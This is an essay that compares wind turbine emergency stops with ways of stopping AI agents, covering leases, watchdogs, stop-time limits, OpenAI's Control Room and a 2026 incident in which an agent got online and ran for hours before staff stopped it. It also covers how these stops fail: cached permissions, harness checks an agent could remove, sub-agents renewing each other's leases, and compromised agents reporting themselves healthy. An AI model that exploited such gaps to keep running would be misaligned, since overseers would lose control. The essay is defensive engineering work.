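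Even an exact figure would not give the probability that the stop fails when needed, because calculating it requires the number of emergency stops as well as the number of collapses. Such records are rare. BARPI, the French office that runs the ARIA database, found that causes had been identified in only 32% of its wind turbine cases, and asked companies to investigate root causes and send in their analyses.

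In February 2008 two turbines in Denmark failed within two days, and the authorities blamed a lack of maintenance for a blade loss, according to IEMA's *Spinning to destruction* (2008). The Danish energy agency then turned out to have no data on how well the country's turbines were maintained. From July of that year, owners had to use certified or approved service firms and report each service to a national register, as the climate minister explained to parliament (Hedegaard (2008), in *Vindmøllehavarier*). The register made late servicing visible, but a record of whether the safety functions worked when tested would have been even more useful.

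### Testing an AI system's stop

The stop for an AI agent can have hidden faults of the same sort. An expired certificate may prevent a stop service from reaching the servers, or a new tool may use credentials that nobody added to the list to be revoked. Neither fault affects the agent's normal work. A live test would withdraw an agent's permission to run while it was doing realistic work, then measure the time until the last change in any outside system. A message confirming that the server has stopped is not enough, because scripts the agent started earlier, or other agents it handed work to, may still be running.

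A yearly test would be far too rare for most software. Turbine parts wear out, whereas software mostly breaks when people change it, which they do constantly. Suppose engineers make ten changes a day to a large agent platform, and one change in a thousand silently disables the stop, which means one hidden fault every 100 days on average. With a yearly test, the stop would be broken about 73% of the time on average (calculated with the exact exponential formula, because λT is too large for the simple one). With a daily test, the figure would be about 0.5%. These numbers are also invented, but this example and the jumper wires at Altona are both reasons to test the stop after every change that could affect it.

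Stopping an agent on a practice job costs much less than stopping a turbine in a strong wind, so companies could run the large number of such tests they would need. If a stop works in all of n independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure probability is about 3/n, so showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. Running all 3,000 on a quiet afternoon would be weaker evidence because they would share the same conditions, so some should take place during heavy load, a network fault or a staff changeover.

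Outsiders can judge the result only if a company publishes the number of attempts, the failures, the stopping times and the parts that the tests left out. An announcement that a drill succeeded gives no failure rate. Reports of failures are particularly useful, because other companies may have the same fault.

Redundancy needs more care in software than in turbines. Three pitch drives of the same design can wear out at different times, but three copies of the same stop program contain the same bugs and will usually fail on the same input. β is then close to 1, and the extra copies add almost nothing. Two stops that work differently protect better. One might make the owners of outside systems refuse the agent's credentials, while the other cuts the network connection of the servers that run it. But if staff must log in to both through the same identity service, an outage of that service disables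 both. Engineers can look for such links by switching off each shared service in turn, under controlled conditions, and then trying both stops.

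## Whether an AI system has a safe state

Technicians can leave a feathered turbine alone for days. It earns nothing in that time, but it does no damage and leaves no job half done. An AI system may not have a state like that. One way to find out is to ask how long the system could stay stopped before the stop caused harm.

Most chatbots can stay stopped for a long time without causing harm, because the user loses only a reply and can ask again later. A coding agent that stops halfway through reorganizing a database may leave an application that fails on its next request. If an AI system that dispatches ambulances stops, trouble begins within minutes. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the city's 911 operators received 3,978 calls on December 20, 2025, the day of a large power cut. At that rate, if the system stopped for ten minutes,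 somebody else would have to handle about 28 calls. A driverless car can stay stopped for hours in a parking space, but not in a freeway lane.

### Three ways to stop a machine

Factory machines raise the same problem, and IEC 60204-1, the standard for their electrical equipment, defines three categories of stop. A Category 0 stop cuts power to the moving parts immediately, so they come to rest without control. A Category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine comes to a controlled halt, then cuts it. A Category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on, so that it can hold its position and resume later. The standard allows only Categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, because a machine that still has power may move again.

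Turbines have a similar range of stops. *Demonstration of a Fault Impact Reduction Control Module for Wind Turbines* (Anderson and Baring-Gould, 2022) describes the three on a 600-kilowatt research turbine at NREL. The normal stop uses measurements of speed and power to slow the rotor steadily, while the generator's output falls over about 37 seconds. This is close to Category 1. The emergency stop disconnects the generator first, so the grid loses all the turbine's power at once. The third stop, used when the controller may be faulty, disconnects the generator and turns the blades at a fixed rate without sensor feedback.

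A category 0 stop suits a chatbot in nearly every case. An exception might be a conversation with someone in distress, which shouldn't end abruptly. The website could then show a stored message with a telephone number, without running the model.

A moving car needs a Category 1 stop, because cutting all power at speed could disable the steering along with the motor. The car should pull over first and then switch off. Vehicle engineers call this stable stop a minimal risk condition, and some risk remains wherever the car ends up. Category 2 suits a short wait at a junction, where the car has to be ready to move again.

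An ambulance dispatch system also needs something like Category 2. The AI stops assigning vehicles, but the list of calls and the position of every ambulance stay on the dispatchers' screens. People still have to make the assignments, so the stop is only the first step of a handover. The coding agent needs Category 1 because of the work it leaves behind.

### What a stop leaves unfinished

Switching off an inference server does not undo or finish what the agent has started, and other agents that received part of the job may keep working.

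Suppose an agent is moving ten million customer records from an old database table to a new one. A database can group changes into a transaction, which it either applies completely or discards. If the whole migration were a single transaction, an abrupt stop would be harmless, because the database would return to its old state. But a transaction that large can lock the table and keep customers waiting, so engineers usually move the records in batches and make each batch permanent before starting the next. A stop after four million records then leaves four million in the new table and six million in the old one, and an application built to find them all in one table will fail.

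Engineers can avoid this by reordering the steps. They first create the new table while the application goes on using the old one. The application then writes every change to both tables while the agent copies the existing records across in batches, recording the last batch it finished. The application starts reading from the new table only when the copy is complete, and the old table stays in place for a few more weeks. The application works at every point, and if the agent stops, a person or another agent can resume from the last recorded batch.

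Many actions outside a database have no such protection. A company can refund a mistaken payment if somebody notices the mistake, but it cannot recall an email that a customer has read. If an agent tells a bank to pay a supplier and stops before the bank replies, its owners don't know whether the money has moved, and repeating the request may pay the supplier twice.

The usual remedy is to log each action on another machine before carrying it out, with a unique number that lets the bank recognize and ignore a repeat. Without such a log, an abrupt stop may erase the best record of what the agent was doing, its list of messages.

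A controlled stop gives the agent more time, which is a drawback if the operators are stopping it because they distrust it. They would not want to rely on a suspect model to do the cleanup. One answer is to cut off the model at once, as in Category 0, and let ordinary software finish the current batch before losing its credentials, as in Category 1. Similarly, when the controller of NREL's research turbine is suspect, the turbine follows a fixed procedure that does not depend on the controller's decisions.

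The cleanup also needs a time limit, or a program that hangs could postpone the stop forever. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers, signals a program to shut down and by default kills it if it is still running after 30 seconds. A batch that takes ten minutes would be cut off, so engineers should choose a batch size that fits the limit. Sometimes finishing the batch would do more damage, as when an agent is deleting the wrong records, so operators also need a way to stop the system abruptly. Someone has to decide beforehand whether the system cleans up first or stops abruptly when no operator is there to choose.

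### Systems that have to keep working

In many modern airliners, computers sit between the pilots' controls and the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. Switching all of these computers off would be unsafe at any point between takeoff and landing. Engineers call such a system fail-operational if it keeps working after a fault.

The standard method is to have several computers calculate the same command and compare the results. If one of three disagrees, the other two outvote it and the system disconnects it. If the remaining two then disagree, the comparison shows that there is a fault but not which computer has it, so the designers must provide more computers or a simpler mode to fall back on. Airbus aircraft have both. As faults accumulate, the aircraft lose some of their automatic protections, and eventually the control surfaces follow the pilot's movements more or less directly. Some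 of the computers also use different hardware and software, so that one design error is less likely to disable them all.

Voting carries over poorly to AI models. Three copies of one model tend to make the same mistake. Two different models may send different ambulances to the same address for equally good reasons, so a disagreement does not prove that either is faulty. A dispatch center would probably do better to check each assignment against simple rules, such as whether the ambulance is free and close enough. If an assignment fails the check or the AI stops responding, a short program could send the nearest free ambulance. Its choices would be worse on average, but engineers could test it thoroughly and predict what it would do.

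### The robotaxis that waited

By default, Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco treated a traffic signal without power as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sent a remote employee a request to confirm that it could go, and it stood still until somebody answered. The answer usually came promptly, according to Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. This is a sensible precaution for one car at one dark signal.

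On December 20, 2025, nearly a third of the city lost power. The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number, the answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark intersections on streets that were already congested. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the category that regulators use for cars that need outside help. The company points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

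After more than 96% of the stops, the cars drove on by themselves. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. (Its summary also has more than 1,500 robotaxis stalling, which seems to count stops as cars.)

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's public account, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. The cars could evidently handle the intersections, but there were too few people to answer their requests for confirmation. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and after the blackout it reported that it was refining them to suit its larger fleet.

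A fairly small rise in demand can turn short waits into long ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, the waits are short. If a blackout raises the number to 25, the backlog grows by five cars a minute. After half an hour 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask waits seven and a half minutes. The real backlog would level off as waiting cars stopped sending new requests. A planner who treated each car's requests as independent would miss this jump in waiting times, just as a planner who treats three pitch drives as independent misses the fault they share.

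According to city records, an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. encountered a disabled Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. Another robotaxi blocked a fire crew heading to an active fire, and one city transit vehicle was stuck for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. SFMTA counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six the previous Saturday. The agency acknowledges that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

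Most of those reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, which prevented new trips but did not clear the streets. Philip Koopman, a researcher on the safety of autonomous vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the company should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have problems. In his view, the cars' software did not seem to be at fault, but the company could not help so many of them at once, and in an earthquake thousands of stopped robotaxis might block the roads. At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo representative said the company had delayed the suspension so that passengers could finish their trips (The Voice of San Francisco).

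Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This weakens the default, though the 7,000 crossings suggest that many of the confirmations were unnecessary. City supervisors remained doubtful about relying on remote staff, some of them in the Philippines, during an emergency. A Waymo product director replied that the staff's location had made no difference in the blackout and that the company could add more staff as demand rose, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

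California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives companies 30 seconds to answer calls from first responders. When emergency officials close off an area, a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. This gives a fleet a different safe state, in which the cars are out of the way rather than just stopped. But the cars can reach it only if they can still drive and receive the order. If an earthquake took down the mobile network, they would have to find a harmless place to stop without instructions.

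A version of Senate Bill 1246 summarized by CalMatters would address the queue by requiring enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote assistance sessions that could run at once. The law also allows fines of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi blocks emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Waymo cars contributed to gridlock again during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, and that the mayor then asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies. In November the company tried stopping in stages. It tracked an approaching storm, reduced its fleet beforehand and paused the service at about 11 a.m., when streets flooded. One car still blocked a flooded intersection, and another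 broke down elsewhere (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, 2026). Two stranded cars are much easier to deal with than dozens, but the storm and the blackout were too different for the comparison to prove much.

### One turbine on a small grid

A single machine can cause similar trouble if enough depends on it. On a large grid, other generators easily make up for one turbine that shuts down. Anderson and Baring-Gould worked through the case of a small, isolated grid with an average demand of 95 kilowatts, a wind turbine and a diesel generator of 100 kilowatts each, and a battery that stores 10 kilowatt-hours.

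In their first calculation, a sensor reading on the turbine passes its limit and the turbine shuts down without warning. The battery has to supply 86% of its maximum power while the diesel generator makes an emergency start. The generator takes 30 seconds to synchronize with the grid and another minute to reach the necessary power. If it failed to synchronize, the whole grid could black out.

In the second calculation, the turbine's controller warns the grid's controller when the sensor approaches its limit, two and a half minutes before the shutdown. The diesel generator starts in time and takes over gradually, and the battery never supplies more than 6% of its maximum. The turbine stops in both cases, so all the benefit comes from the warning. The calculations model power flow and leave out the grid's stability, so they show the strain on the battery and the generator but not how likely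 a blackout would be.

The battery's size also limits how long the generator can take to start. At average demand, a full battery could power this grid alone for a little over six minutes, and the generator needs a minute and a half. For an AI service with a backup, the comparable times are how long the service can do without the AI and how long the backup needs to take over. If a dispatch center can tolerate a two-minute gap but its staff need ten minutes to understand the situation, it has no safe way to stop the AI, even if the staff are capable and nearby.

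It also matters how much of the work stops at the same time. A hospital that uses an AI model only for scheduling can probably manage without it for a day. If triage, scheduling and the pharmacy all depend on the same model, stopping it halts all three together, even if losing any one of them alone would be minor.

If the sensor reading levels off below the limit after a warning, the diesel generator has burned fuel for nothing. Some faults also appear too suddenly for any warning. But a warning gives time to reduce a system's work before stopping it. In another of the calculations, a 2-megawatt turbine with an overheating generator cuts its power to half and then settles at three-quarters. It produces 18 megawatt-hours before technicians restore it to normal, compared with one megawatt-hour for a turbine that simply shuts down. An AI agent could step down in a similar way by losing permission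 to change anything but keeping permission to read. That would be enough to prevent damage to a database, but not to prevent a data leak.

### Falling back to a weaker model or to people

Some people who work on AI safety have proposed that providers prepare to replace a dangerous model with a weaker one that they have more reason to trust. The provider would choose the weaker model beforehand, adapt each customer's instructions to it and test it on the customer's work. In an emergency, the provider would redirect requests to it until engineers had found and fixed the fault. Suppose a bank uses a strong model to detect fraud, and evidence appears that the model is helping the fraudsters. An older model could take over within minutes. Because it would miss more fraud, the bank might set it to flag more transactions and bring in extra staff to check them.

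The main advantage of a tested replacement is that it makes it easier to decide to stop the AI system. An operator who knows that stopping it will halt a payment system or a hospital ward will wait for more evidence, possibly for too long. With the replacement running, a false alarm lowers quality somewhat for a few hours, so the operator can act on a suspicion.

An older model kept as a fallback may share the fault, particularly if the trouble is a malicious prompt that works on both models. It needs servers that are free in an emergency, and it shouldn't depend on the same login system or network as the model it replaces. The gap in ability between the two models is harder to fix. When a new model arrives, its predecessor can still do most of the work. Some years later, customers may have built their work around tasks that no model with a long safety record can do. The provider can keep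 qualifying newer models as replacements, but each will have a shorter record than the last, so the case for trusting it will be weaker.

People are the other possible replacement. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, an article by McEachran (2026), argues that organizations need a plan for a shutdown, which could disrupt work around the world. But people lose skills they don't practice. After a few years with an AI dispatcher, a center will have hired people who have never assigned an ambulance themselves, and its written procedures will refer to screens that go blank when the AI stops.

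In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand. The readings recovered within about a minute, but the crew put the aircraft into a stall, and it hit the ocean a little over four minutes after the handover, killing all 228 people aboard. The pilots were qualified, and their profession trains for emergencies more than most, but French investigators listed the crew's lack of training in manual flying at high altitude among the factors.

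Training cannot make up for a shortage of staff. If an AI system lets one dispatcher do the work of six, stopping it leaves that person with the work of six people. The event that stops the system may also increase demand. Emergency calls in San Francisco rose by about 40% on the day of the blackout, and a similar rise would leave the dispatcher with the work of more than eight. Keeping the other five dispatchers on staff would remove most of the savings that justified the AI.

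The best way to show that a fallback works is to use it. A dispatch center could run one shift a month without its AI, measure how long staff take to start assigning ambulances reliably, and compare that with the gap the service can tolerate. As with other proof tests, testing only on quiet shifts would make the fallback look better than it is, but testing on busy ones may make patients wait longer. The center could start with recordings of past calls, which put no one at risk, and move to live shifts once staff could keep up. After a real stop, the AI could return first as an adviser, while people still made the assignments and noted where they disagreed with it.

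## Stopping on silence: keep-alive signals and leases

Even if an AI system has a safe state, something has to put it there when its operators lose contact. On a turbine, the loss of current releases energy stored in the hub. A program has no stored energy pushing it toward a stop, so engineers have to make its permission to run expire.

Railways built an early version of this, the dead man's handle, for drivers working alone. The driver must keep the spring-loaded handle pressed. If the driver faints and lets go, the spring returns the handle, which cuts the motors and applies the brakes.

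In January 2003, a train driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack at the controls. The train had a foot pedal designed to apply the brakes if the driver released it, but the weight of his legs held it down, and the train ran on until it derailed on a curve. Seven people died, including the driver. Many railways also use a vigilance device, which sounds an alarm at intervals and brakes the train unless the driver responds. The watchdog relay on the Sandia turbines likewise accepts only a signal that keeps changing.

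### Watchdogs and heartbeats

A watchdog timer counts down from perhaps two seconds, usually in circuitry separate from the program it monitors. While the program runs normally, it keeps resetting the timer. If the program hangs, the timer reaches zero and restarts the machine or switches off its outputs.

A watchdog's protection depends on which part of the program resets its counter. If a small clock routine running beside the main loop does it, the main loop can hang for hours without triggering the watchdog. Programmers therefore put the reset in the main loop, after a check that each task has made progress. Some watchdogs also treat a reset that comes too early as a fault, because a program stuck in a tight loop may send thousands of resets a second.

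Most watchdogs exist to keep a machine working, so they restart it. Kubernetes, for example, restarts a program that repeatedly fails its health check. If an agent stopped because it lost contact with its operators, an automatic restart would undo the stop. The agent needs to stay stopped until a person releases it, as the V27 does after an emergency stop.

A heartbeat is a message that one machine sends to another at regular intervals to show that it is still running. Usually the machine doing the work sends it to a monitor. Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, explain that an agent that has crashed or lost its connection cannot answer questions about its state, so a monitor has to infer the failure from a missing message. But a healthy agent that has only lost its connection is just as silent, and it may go on working.

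Stopping such an agent requires a signal that travels in the other direction. The operators' side repeatedly sends a keep-alive signal that allows the system to keep running, like the continuous signal that Sandia's control building sends to its turbines. If the network fails, both this signal and the heartbeat disappear. The missing heartbeat alerts the operators, but they can no longer reach the agent. Losing the keep-alive signal can still stop it.

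### Permission that expires

Designers of shared file systems faced a related problem in the 1980s. Workstations kept copies of files from a central server, which could not safely change a file while a workstation might still be using its copy. A crashed workstation could therefore block a change indefinitely. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed that each workstation's rights over its copy expire after a fixed term. During the term, the server must get the workstation's approval before changing the file. If the workstation doesn't answer, the server waits for the term to end and then makes the change. Terms of about ten seconds gave most of the benefit of much longer ones.

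The machine that grants a lease and the machine that holds it can both work out when it ends, so ending it requires no message. An AI agent's lease would be permission to run that expires at a set time unless renewed, and each keep-alive signal would renew it. A 60-second lease renewed every 15 seconds survives two lost renewals in a row but not three. A shorter lease would stop the agent sooner but cause more needless stops.

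The conditions for renewing a lease matter as much as its length. If a script renews the lease every 15 seconds whatever happens, the lease shows only that the script is running. The agent would continue even if everybody on the operations team were locked out of their accounts, much as the train did with the driver's legs on the pedal. A better script would renew the lease only while the monitoring works and a member of staff has confirmed within the last few hours that someone is in charge. The agent would then stop within a minute or two of a network failure, but it could still run for hours after the staff lost access.

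### Who enforces the expiry

The easiest place to check a lease is inside the agent's own harness, the program that runs its loop. Before each step, the harness checks the clock and exits if the lease has expired. This fails if the harness hangs, the check has a bug, or an update leaves the check out. A coding agent that can edit its harness's files could also remove the check by accident while tidying up the code.

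A harness can act on an expired lease even if it checks the lease correctly. Suppose it confirms that 20 seconds remain, and the cloud provider then pauses the harness's virtual machine for five minutes to move it to other hardware. When the machine resumes, the harness continues from the next line and sends a command to the database, although the lease expired more than four minutes earlier. Another check just before the command would make this less likely but not prevent it, because the pause could still come between the check and the command.

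Database engineers keep delayed commands from taking effect by having the database check the lease behind each command. Each new lease has a higher number than the last, and every command includes its lease's number. Once the database has received a command with number 34, it rejects any with number 33. If an agent loses contact and no successor takes out a new lease, the database also needs to compare the old lease's expiry with its own clock.

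An AI agent depends on several outside systems that could enforce a lease in this way, and each one stops something different.

| Where the check happens | What expiry stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's harness | The agent loop, if the harness works correctly | Everything, if the harness hangs or skips the check |
| The inference server | New output from the model | Scripts and outside jobs that the agent has already started |
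| A gateway that carries all tool calls | New actions through the gateway | Model output, and actions by any other route |
| The systems that accept the agent's credentials | New requests made with those credentials | Work that those systems have already accepted |

Checking at the inference server is attractive because an agent cannot choose its next step without the model. But it does little to stop a script that is already deleting files. To stop the script, the operators need the last kind of check, with credentials that expire along with the lease. Some designers would put the check at a still lower level, in the chips.

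The enforcing layer usually has to check with a permission service whether a lease is still valid, and that service can break. The layer fails closed if it then blocks requests and fails open if it lets them through. Websites often fail open deliberately, so that a fault in a minor check does not lock out every customer. In a default stop, failing open could let the AI system keep running after its operators lose control, because the event that cuts them off may well take down the permission service too.

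### The longest time to stop

A lease gives operators something that an ordinary stop command cannot, an upper limit on how long the system can run after they lose contact. The limit is

T_max = L + ε + C + A

where L is the length of the lease, ε the clock error, C the longest time for which the enforcing layer may reuse a cached permission, and A the longest time needed to finish an action already under way.

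To see why the terms add up, suppose a lease lasts 60 seconds, the clock may lose one second in that time, the enforcing layer reuses each answer for up to 30 seconds, and the slowest tool call takes 45 seconds. The worst moment for the connection to fail is just after a renewal, when the full 60 seconds remain. The slow clock stretches this to 61 seconds. Just before the lease expires, the enforcing layer checks it and stores the answer that it is valid, so the agent can start new actions until second 91. If the agent starts the slowest tool call at the last moment, the system runs until 136 seconds after the failure, more than twice the length of the lease.

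Designers can remove the cache term, and lower the limit to 106 seconds, by storing the lease's expiry time with the cached answer and having the system ignore the answer after that time. This does not help when operators can still reach the permission service and want to cancel a lease early, because the cached answer remains valid. A commanded stop could then take up to 75 seconds, with 30 seconds for caching and 45 seconds for the last action.

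Clock error can be much larger than one second. If the lease expires at a set time of day and the enforcing server's clock is five minutes slow, every lease lasts five minutes too long. Counting elapsed seconds is more reliable, since an ordinary computer's clock typically drifts by less than 100 parts per million, or six thousandths of a second per minute. But some elapsed-time counters stop while a machine is asleep, and if the server starts counting when a renewal arrives, any network delay extends the lease. Gray and Cheriton have the lease holder subtract the message's travel time and an allowance for clock error from the lease's length. A simple way to get a similar result is to start counting when the renewal request is sent.

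The time needed to finish the action already under way is often the largest term. Replacing the 45-second tool call in the first example with a ten-minute database batch raises the limit to 691 seconds, about eleven and a half minutes, and shortening the lease would hardly reduce it. Long replies from the model cause a similar delay if the inference server checks permission only when a request arrives. Checking again every second during the reply would cut that delay to about a second. Some actions, such as a payment that the bank has already accepted, have no useful time limit, and for these the formula gives only the time until the agent can no longer start new ones.

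### OpenAI's Control Room

In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built a default stop of this general kind for its own research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as a central system for tracking and stopping the jobs that run models across the company's research infrastructure. The system works with the company's misalignment monitoring, in which one model checks another's reasoning and actions for signs of trouble.

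The Chinese news report *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026) describes how OpenAI's system stops a job. When monitoring detects a possible problem, it raises an alert or pauses the job directly, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated. The next time the job requests model output, the inference engine checks the job's permission and refuses the request. The job's own program may still be running, but it gets no more output from the model.

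Model output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. According to 凤凰网, the delay comes from a cache in the authorization step, and OpenAI is working toward an immediate stop. Most of the 35 seconds is therefore C in the formula, the time during which an engine can act on an authorization it received before the decision.

Such a cache reduces the number of checks. With a hypothetical 20,000 jobs each asking for model output every two seconds, checking every request would take 10,000 queries a second. Reusing each job's answer for 30 seconds would reduce this to about 670. To stop jobs quickly while keeping the load small, an engineer could send cancellations to the engines as soon as they were issued and let cached answers expire as a backup. A commanded stop would then take effect almost immediately when the network worked. If the network failed, the default stop would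 still take effect within 30 seconds.

Control Room also fails closed. If it breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the inference engines refuse all requests that depend on it until it recovers. This is the part most like a feathering turbine, since destroying the means of control also stops the thing being controlled. The 35-second figure applies to deliberately stopping a job, but cached answers would probably delay the default stop by a similar amount.

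Accounts of what the system covers differ slightly. OpenAI says it connects every research job that uses model output, including data processing and agents' practice and test runs. 凤凰网 reports that it covers all research on frontier models, the company's most capable, and that OpenAI is extending it to other research. Services for the public run on a separate, more centralized system with its own ways of taking a model offline, so the 35-second figure does not apply to ChatGPT.

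The default stop also covers only the connection between Control Room and the inference engines. The engines refuse requests when Control Room goes silent, but Control Room stops a job only after the monitor sends that job's number. If the monitor crashed, it would send no numbers and the jobs would keep their permission, unless OpenAI had also made the monitor's silence a reason to stop.

### A stop that took two and a half hours

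An incident two months earlier shows how much this link can matter. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the timeline from OpenAI's incident report. On September 20, 2026, an alert flagged a training run about 12 minutes after the trouble began, and a staff member acknowledged the alert three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

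Detection was fast, and a person responded almost at once. Nearly all of the delay came afterward, while the run still had permission to continue because nothing had revoked it. A 35-second limit on carrying out a decision would have made little difference by itself, since 35 seconds is about 0.4% of two and a half hours and the limit starts only when a person or program decides to stop the job.

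In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had already said that teams were expected to pause a flagged activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that the flag was false. By that standard, the run should have stopped about two hours sooner than it did. But a rule of this sort is still a commanded stop, because someone has to notice that 30 minutes have passed and act.

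The same rule could work as a lease. When an alert fired, the permission service would shorten the job's lease to 30 minutes and restore it only if a reviewer found that the alert was false. On the September timeline, the permission would have expired 42 minutes after the trouble began, whereas the run actually lasted roughly 162 minutes. Acknowledging the alert should not extend the lease, because, like pressing a train's vigilance button, it shows that someone is awake but not that anyone has examined the problem and found it harmless.

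This version still requires the alert to reach the permission service, and if the connection broke, the lease would keep its full length. In a stricter design, the monitor would review a job's activity every few minutes and renew the lease only if it found nothing wrong. A crashed monitor, a lost message or an unresolved alert would then stop the job. However, a slow monitor would also stop healthy jobs, and a monitor that wrongly approved a job would keep renewing its lease.

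### Agents that start other agents

An agent can divide a job among sub-agents, which may start sub-agents of their own and keep working after the first agent stops. Operating systems have long had the same problem with ordinary programs. When a program on Unix or Linux exits, any programs it started that are still running are called orphans. By default they keep running, with a system process as their new parent.

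If each agent passes a stop order on to the agents it started, a crashed agent in the middle keeps the order from reaching those below it. Sending the order directly to every agent on a central list avoids that problem but still depends on every message arriving. Suppose an agent starts five sub-agents, each of these starts five, and each of those starts five more, making 155 sub-agents in all. If each stop message has a 99.9% chance of arriving, independently of the others, there is a 14% chance that at least one sub-agent misses its message and keeps running. With leases, a lost message can only cause a sub-agent to stop when it should have continued.

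Leases for sub-agents need care, however. Suppose that each agent grants 60-second leases to the agents it starts. The operators lose contact, and the first agent runs for its remaining 60 seconds. Just before the end, it renews its sub-agent's lease for another 60 seconds, and the sub-agent later does the same for the next one down. With d levels of sub-agents, the last one can run for

(d + 1) · L

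before the clock error, caching and unfinished actions add their share. Three levels and a 60-second lease give four minutes. If two agents can renew each other's leases, they can run forever.

The remedy is to let no lease outlast the one it came from. If the first agent has 20 seconds left, it can grant its sub-agents at most 20 seconds, and they can pass on no more than what remains of that. All the leases then expire within 60 seconds of the operators' last renewal, however many levels of sub-agents there are. The enforcing layer has to apply this rule, since an agent with a bug might grant longer leases than it should.

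A simpler approach is to give every agent in the family the same job number. An inference server can then stop output for all of them at once by refusing that number, even if nobody has a complete list of the agents. This works only if each sub-agent inherits the number automatically. If an agent starts a helper through an ordinary account with another model provider, the server has no record of that helper.

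Some orphans need the equivalent of a Category 1 stop. If a sub-agent is halfway through a batch of database changes, the operators can give it a fixed extra period, such as two minutes, to finish the batch without starting another or creating new agents. They can also limit every sub-agent's lifetime to perhaps an hour, so that one that keeps receiving renewals by mistake still stops.

Scheduled tasks are easier to miss. An agent might schedule a script for 3 a.m. and then lose its lease at midnight. The script isn't running when the lease expires, so there is nothing to stop, but it will still start at 3 a.m. To prevent this, the scheduler should check the original job's lease before starting the script, and refuse if the lease has expired.

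Operators also need to see which agents are still running, and the Agent Status Protocol, which Gosmar and colleagues proposed in October 2026, would give them a common way to do so. Each agent sends short messages about its state to a status server and declares how often it will send a heartbeat. If the server receives no heartbeat for 2.5 times that interval, it marks the agent as unreachable. With a ten-second interval, the server waits 25 seconds, so one heartbeat can be lost and the next can arrive up to five seconds late.

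The server can also detect an agent that is still running but no longer making progress, the same fault that a well-placed watchdog reset catches. Because a faulty or compromised agent may report that it is healthy, a warning from an operator or a separate safety program can override the agent's report. Gosmar and colleagues offer all this as a first draft for discussion, not an approved standard.

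Marking an agent as unreachable does not stop it. If only its link to the status server has failed, the agent can keep calling tools and changing files while the dashboard shows it as lost. Even a quarantined agent can still be running. Other agents respond to the quarantine label by routing work elsewhere, which limits the damage only if the quarantined agent depends on them.

The protocol could become part of a default stop if the gateway for tool calls checked each agent's status on the status server and refused calls from agents marked unreachable. Operators would then have to limit the heartbeat interval, because each agent declares its own. An agent with a ten-minute interval could be silent for 25 minutes before the server marked it unreachable.

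All of these methods assume that one organization controls the systems that enforce the stop. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three situations. In the first, one organization governs every agent and can act on the whole system. In the second, several organizations deploy agents in a shared environment under agreed rules, and none of them can act on the whole system. In the third, agents operate on the open internet, where no central authority governs them.

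Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent asks a supplier's agent to arrange a delivery, and the retailer then loses control of its own agent. The retailer's lease can expire on time, and its systems can refuse further requests made with credentials it issued. But the supplier's agent runs on the supplier's servers and may already have booked a truck. The retailer could put an expiry time on the original request, and the two companies could agree that the supplier's agent will abandon unfinished work after that time unless the retailer confirms it. The supplier would have to enforce the agreement, though, and any haulage company its agent had hired would have to accept the same terms.

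## The cost of needless stops, and what lawmakers ask for

A needless stop costs a wind turbine's owner little. A 5-megawatt turbine running at 40% of its capacity loses six megawatt-hours in a three-hour stop, worth about $300 at $50 per megawatt-hour. The stop also causes some gearbox wear. For a fleet of AI servers, the loss depends on how often signals are lost and how many servers lose them at once.

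### If signals failed at random

Suppose that each server should receive a keep-alive signal every 10 seconds, that the network loses one signal in 1,000, and that a server stops after three misses in a row. If the losses are independent, any three consecutive signals all go missing with a probability of one in a billion. A year contains about 3.15 million signals, and a run of misses could begin at any of them, so one server can expect

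3,150,000 × (1/1,000)³ ≈ 0.003

needless stops a year. A fleet of 100,000 servers can expect about 315, or six a week. If each stop costs ten minutes of one server's time, the fleet loses about 53 server-hours out of 876 million.

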